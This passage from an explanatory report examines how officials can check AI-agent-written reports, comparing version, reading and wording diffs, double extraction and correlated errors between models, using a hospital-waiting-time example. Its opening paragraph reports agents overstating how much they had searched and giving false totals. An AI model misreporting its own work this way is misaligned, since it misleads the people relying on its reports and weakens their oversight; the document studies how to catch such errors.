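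Clearer tool output also helps at the start of the process. When the archive's tool output included the tools' limits, the share of answers in which agents overstated how much they had searched fell from 100% to 8%, and the share that gave a false total fell from 62% to zero. The new output also included instructions for handling the limits, so disclosing them may not account for the whole improvement. For the hospital report, the extraction software could add a line such as "Column headings missing", and the checker could read an image of the original page instead of the extracted text.

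This would expose the wrong year for Region B, but not the double counting in the national total, because neither the agent nor the checker would see the footnote in the uncited document. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, found the same limit when they watched six food scientists check AI answers. The scientists used their knowledge of the field to spot some omissions, but none could verify information that was missing from both the retrieved material and that knowledge. An official who knows that patients can join two regional lists might question the 412,000 even without a flag.

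## Diff views between versions, readings and sources

A diff view shows where two texts or readings differ and leaves the reviewer to decide which is correct, whereas a checker has to judge whether a figure is right. Programmers review code with diffs, and tracked changes in a word processor work the same way.

Three kinds of diff view are useful for an agent's report. A version diff shows what changed since the last approved version. A reading diff shows where two separate extractions of the same documents disagree. A wording diff compares a sentence from the report with the source's wording, so that a changed number, date or qualifier stands out.

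Suppose the official approved a version of the hospital report in March 2026, and the agent sends an update in June. Six of the 40 figures are new or have changed, including the 38% and the 12,400 patients. The other three errors were already in the March version.

| Wrong figure | Version diff | Reading diff | Wording diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 days, Region C | Hidden, because it hasn't changed | 94 against "not found" | 94 against a blank |
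| 38%, Region F | Marked as new | Same value, but from different documents | 38% against a blank |
| 71 days, Region B | Hidden, because it hasn't changed | 71 against 83 | 2025 against 2023 |
| 12,400 patients, Region H | Marked as new | 12,400 against the actual count | "Fell to" against "forecast" |
| 412,000 patients in all regions | Hidden, because it hasn't changed | Hidden if both readings add up the ten lists | Hidden, because all ten inputs match |

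The column for the reading diff assumes that the second reading gets the first four figures right.

### Changes since the last approved version

At two minutes per figure, the official can check all six changes in 12 minutes and catch both errors. Checking figures at random for 20 minutes would catch one error on average. The version diff does better only because a third of the changed figures are wrong. If errors were equally common in old and new figures, the six changes would contain 0.75 errors on average, the same as any other six figures.

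Skipping unchanged figures makes sense if somebody has already checked them, but approval doesn't guarantee that. If the official checked only ten figures in March, the version diff treats the other 30 as settled too. Later diffs then won't flag an error that got through once. The software could instead record which figures a reviewer has compared with a source and keep the rest marked until someone checks them.

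A version diff also can't show a figure that should have changed but didn't. If Region B publishes a corrected table in May and the agent leaves the old average in place, the sentence is the same in both versions. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a survey of developers, one reviewer described the same problem in code, having to find "which files/lines (if any) should have also changed but were not modified". If a provenance record ties each figure to a cell, software could also compare the source documents and list every figure whose cell has changed since March.

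### Long lists of changes

The closest evidence on version diffs comes from code review, in which a programmer checks a colleague's changes before they take effect. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change that covered five files. They planted one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last, and swapped the two for about half of the developers.

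When the file with a faulty condition came first, 34 of 56 developers (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. For the other defect, the rates were 52% and 43%, a smaller gap that could be chance. The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. More than 70% of the developers didn't think position had affected their result.

Five files of about 50 lines each is a fairly small change. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analyzed 330,343 changes from 182 software projects. With each additional file in a change, the odds that any given file received a review comment fell by about 8.7%. If that rate held, adding ten files would cut the odds by about 60%.

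A file without comments may have nothing wrong with it, so this doesn't measure missed errors. Rahman and colleagues also looked at which files later needed a bug fix. The rate was lowest for changes of around ten files. It was higher for very large changes and for very small ones, perhaps because a tiny change gives the reviewer too little context. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a fix.

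Older studies also support smaller changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites 2015 research in which the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. In 2,500 reviews at Cisco, reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines, according to an analysis CM Crossroads published after the study ended in 2006. The vendor of the review software wrote that analysis. Nobody planted defects in the code, so the larger changes may have had fewer defects per line to find.

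If reports resemble code in this respect, an agent should send small updates, and the diff should list the most important changes first. In page order, the national total might come last, when the official has the least attention left.

### Warnings on an AI model's edits

An agent that updates a report may also reword sentences whose figures haven't changed, and an ordinary version diff would mark all of them. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 professionals about what they do when a chatbot returns a revised document. Most copied parts of it into their own draft by hand, but 17% said they used the new version as it was.

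Laban and colleagues built InkSync, an editor in which the AI model proposes small edits inside the document. Each edit shows the deleted and inserted words, and the writer accepts or dismisses it. InkSync also warns the writer when an edit contains new information, suggests web searches to verify it, and later highlights all the AI-written text for an audit.

Researchers tested the safeguards with 35 people who adapted emails for a fictional travel agency. They had set up GPT-4 so that about half of its suggestions contained a factual error. People kept 23.4% of the wrong edits out of their emails without warnings or suggested searches, and 43.5% with both. When a participant also audited the finished email, the safeguards together prevented or detected 73% of the wrong edits.

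Without the warnings, people could still see exactly which words each edit would insert, but they accepted about three in four of the wrong edits. Marking a change therefore doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. The experiment can't show whether the marking helped, because everyone had it. Participants also seem to have done the task without warnings first, so practice may explain part of the improvement with warnings.

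The warnings were accurate. Laban and colleagues checked by hand whether each of 200 edits added information, and they agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. Verifying an edit took 44 seconds on average. In the hospital report, these warnings could separate the six changed figures from dozens of harmless rewordings. But they might miss an edit that turns "should fall to 12,400" into "fell to 12,400", because removing a qualifier adds no information, so the software should treat a lost qualifier as a changed figure.

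### Two extractions of the same documents

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question, have long used diffs between readings. Two people extract the data from each study without seeing each other's work, then resolve any differences in what they extracted. Another method takes less work: one person extracts the data and another checks it, much as the official checks the agent.

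Errors are common when one person abstracts data alone. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, a 2016 trial protocol, cites an error rate of about 30%, counting even small discrepancies. The rate was similar for experienced and inexperienced people. In the researchers' own pilot data, numerical results had the most errors.

Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only one study that compared two independent extractors with one extractor and a checker. In that 2006 study of 30 clinical trials, the two independent extractors made fewer errors, and the reported difference was 21.7%. Mathes and colleagues call this a risk difference in their text and a relative difference in their table, so it could mean 21.7 percentage points or about a fifth fewer errors.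 Double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average, and neither method significantly changed the combined results of the six analyses that used the data.

An AI model can do one of the two extractions. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that the model agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of the data and got 5.2% wrong. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit and ChatGPT with pairs of human extractors on 30 articles. Of the data Elicit extracted, 92% were correct, compared with 91% for ChatGPT.

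The largest of these studies, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), had people check data that Claude models had extracted from 63 studies, instead of extracting it independently. Accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 89.0% when people did everything, and using AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

For the hospital report, the second extractor should receive a question such as "What was the average wait in Region B in 2025?" without the agent's answer. The software should then compare sources as well as values. If it compared only values, the 38% would pass, because the second extractor would find the same percentage in the national audit.

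### Errors that both readers make

Double extraction works best when the two readers make different mistakes. If both wrongly report 71 days for Region B, the reading diff won't show the error. Shared mistakes matter more when nobody checks the figures the readers agree on. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a trial of Claude Sonnet 4.6, specifies that an adjudicator will check only the disagreements.

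Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two readers are wrong together:

*share both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both readers are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent. This rises to a maximum of 5% if the worse reader is also wrong whenever the better reader is.

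Suppose the agent and a second extractor each get five of the 40 hospital figures wrong, and that they give the same wrong answer whenever both get a figure wrong. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where they share three of the five.

| | Independent errors | Three shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.6 | 3 |
| Only the agent wrong | 4.4 | 2 |
| Only the second extractor wrong | 4.4 | 2 |
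| Disagreements to settle | 8.8 | 4 |
| Time at two minutes each | 17.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Agent's errors left in the report | 0.6 | 3 |

A short list of disagreements can mean that both readers are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. When they make the same mistakes, the official finishes sooner and may conclude that the report is better, although it still contains five times as many errors.

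Shared errors seem to be common. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extracted 384 pieces of data from eight studies of knee surgery. GPT-5.2 got 25 wrong and Gemini got 21 wrong. If the errors were independent, we would expect about 1.4 items that both models got wrong. There were 15, so about 60% of GPT-5.2's errors were on items Gemini also got wrong.

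Some items are harder to extract than others, and that alone can make both models err on the same items. The published counts don't show how often the two models gave the same wrong answer. When their wrong answers differed, a diff between the two readings would still expose the error. Eight studies on one topic are also too few to establish a general rate.

*Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* gives a clearer count for two older models, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They gave the same answer to 342 of 391 questions, and 94% of those answers were correct, so a diff between their readings would miss about 20 errors. When the models disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was right only 41% of the time and Claude 50%, so disagreements were a good place to look for errors.

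Each model then saw the other's answer. The models came to agree on 25 of the 49 disputed items, but only 76% of those agreed answers were right. Letting the models settle their differences would have hidden about six more errors, so the official should see the original disagreements.

### Would a different model help?

Using models from two companies may make their errors only slightly more independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights on true and false claims. When they read each model's verdict from its internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they were from the same family and 8.9% when they were from different families. With another method, this share was slightly higher for different families than for the same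 family.

In the hospital example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the expected number of shared errors from 2.2 to 1.8. A more accurate second model could help more, because the formula also depends on the error rates. However, the correlations may not carry over, because judging whether a claim is true is a different task from extracting a figure.

Other studies find that models from different companies make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than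 chance would predict.

How often models make the same errors depends on the task. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics test, but each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of a different set of 52 models. An office should therefore measure shared errors on its own kind of documents.

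A person may be a better second reader than another model. In *OpenExtract* (2026), AI models that extracted data from ten papers agreed more with each other than with the two human researchers. But the researchers had discussed how to interpret the data, and the models' instructions didn't cover all of those discussions. The official would have time to be the second reader only for the few figures the decision depends on.

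### The report's wording against the source's

An ordinary diff compares two texts word by word, which works badly for a paraphrase because almost every word differs. A useful diff would compare the parts of a claim, such as its value, unit, date and what it measures.

The research on code review contains a real example. Rahman and colleagues describe the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in their introduction, and the two papers differ in more than style:

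| Part of the claim | Rahman and colleagues | Fregnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64% | 64% |
| What it measures | How likely reviewers are to find a bug | The odds of finding it |
| Comparison | Higher in the first file than in the last | Lower in the last file than in the first |
| What it applies to | Bugs in general | One of two planted defects |

The digits match, but 64% lower odds doesn't mean that reviewers were 64% more likely to find the bug in the first file, because odds are the chance of finding a bug divided by the chance of missing it. Reviewers found it 69% more often there. The mistake barely changes the number, but the description also leaves out the defect for which position had no clear effect. A wording diff would show the reader both changes.

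For Region H, the same layout would show 12,400 on both sides, with "measured" beside "forecast". The software can make mistakes when it splits a sentence into parts. If it misses the caption that contains "forecast", the two sides will match and the official may approve the figure with more confidence than before. The display should therefore keep the original passage in view and print "not stated" when the software finds no date or qualifier.

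None of these studies tested a diff view with people reviewing an agent-written report, so the case for a wording diff is inferred from related work. Worledge and colleagues found that rewording slows checking, which suggests that a diff should save reviewers time by doing part of the comparison for them. It is less clear that they would catch more errors, because the hover labels in Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' experiment made people faster but no better at finding errors.
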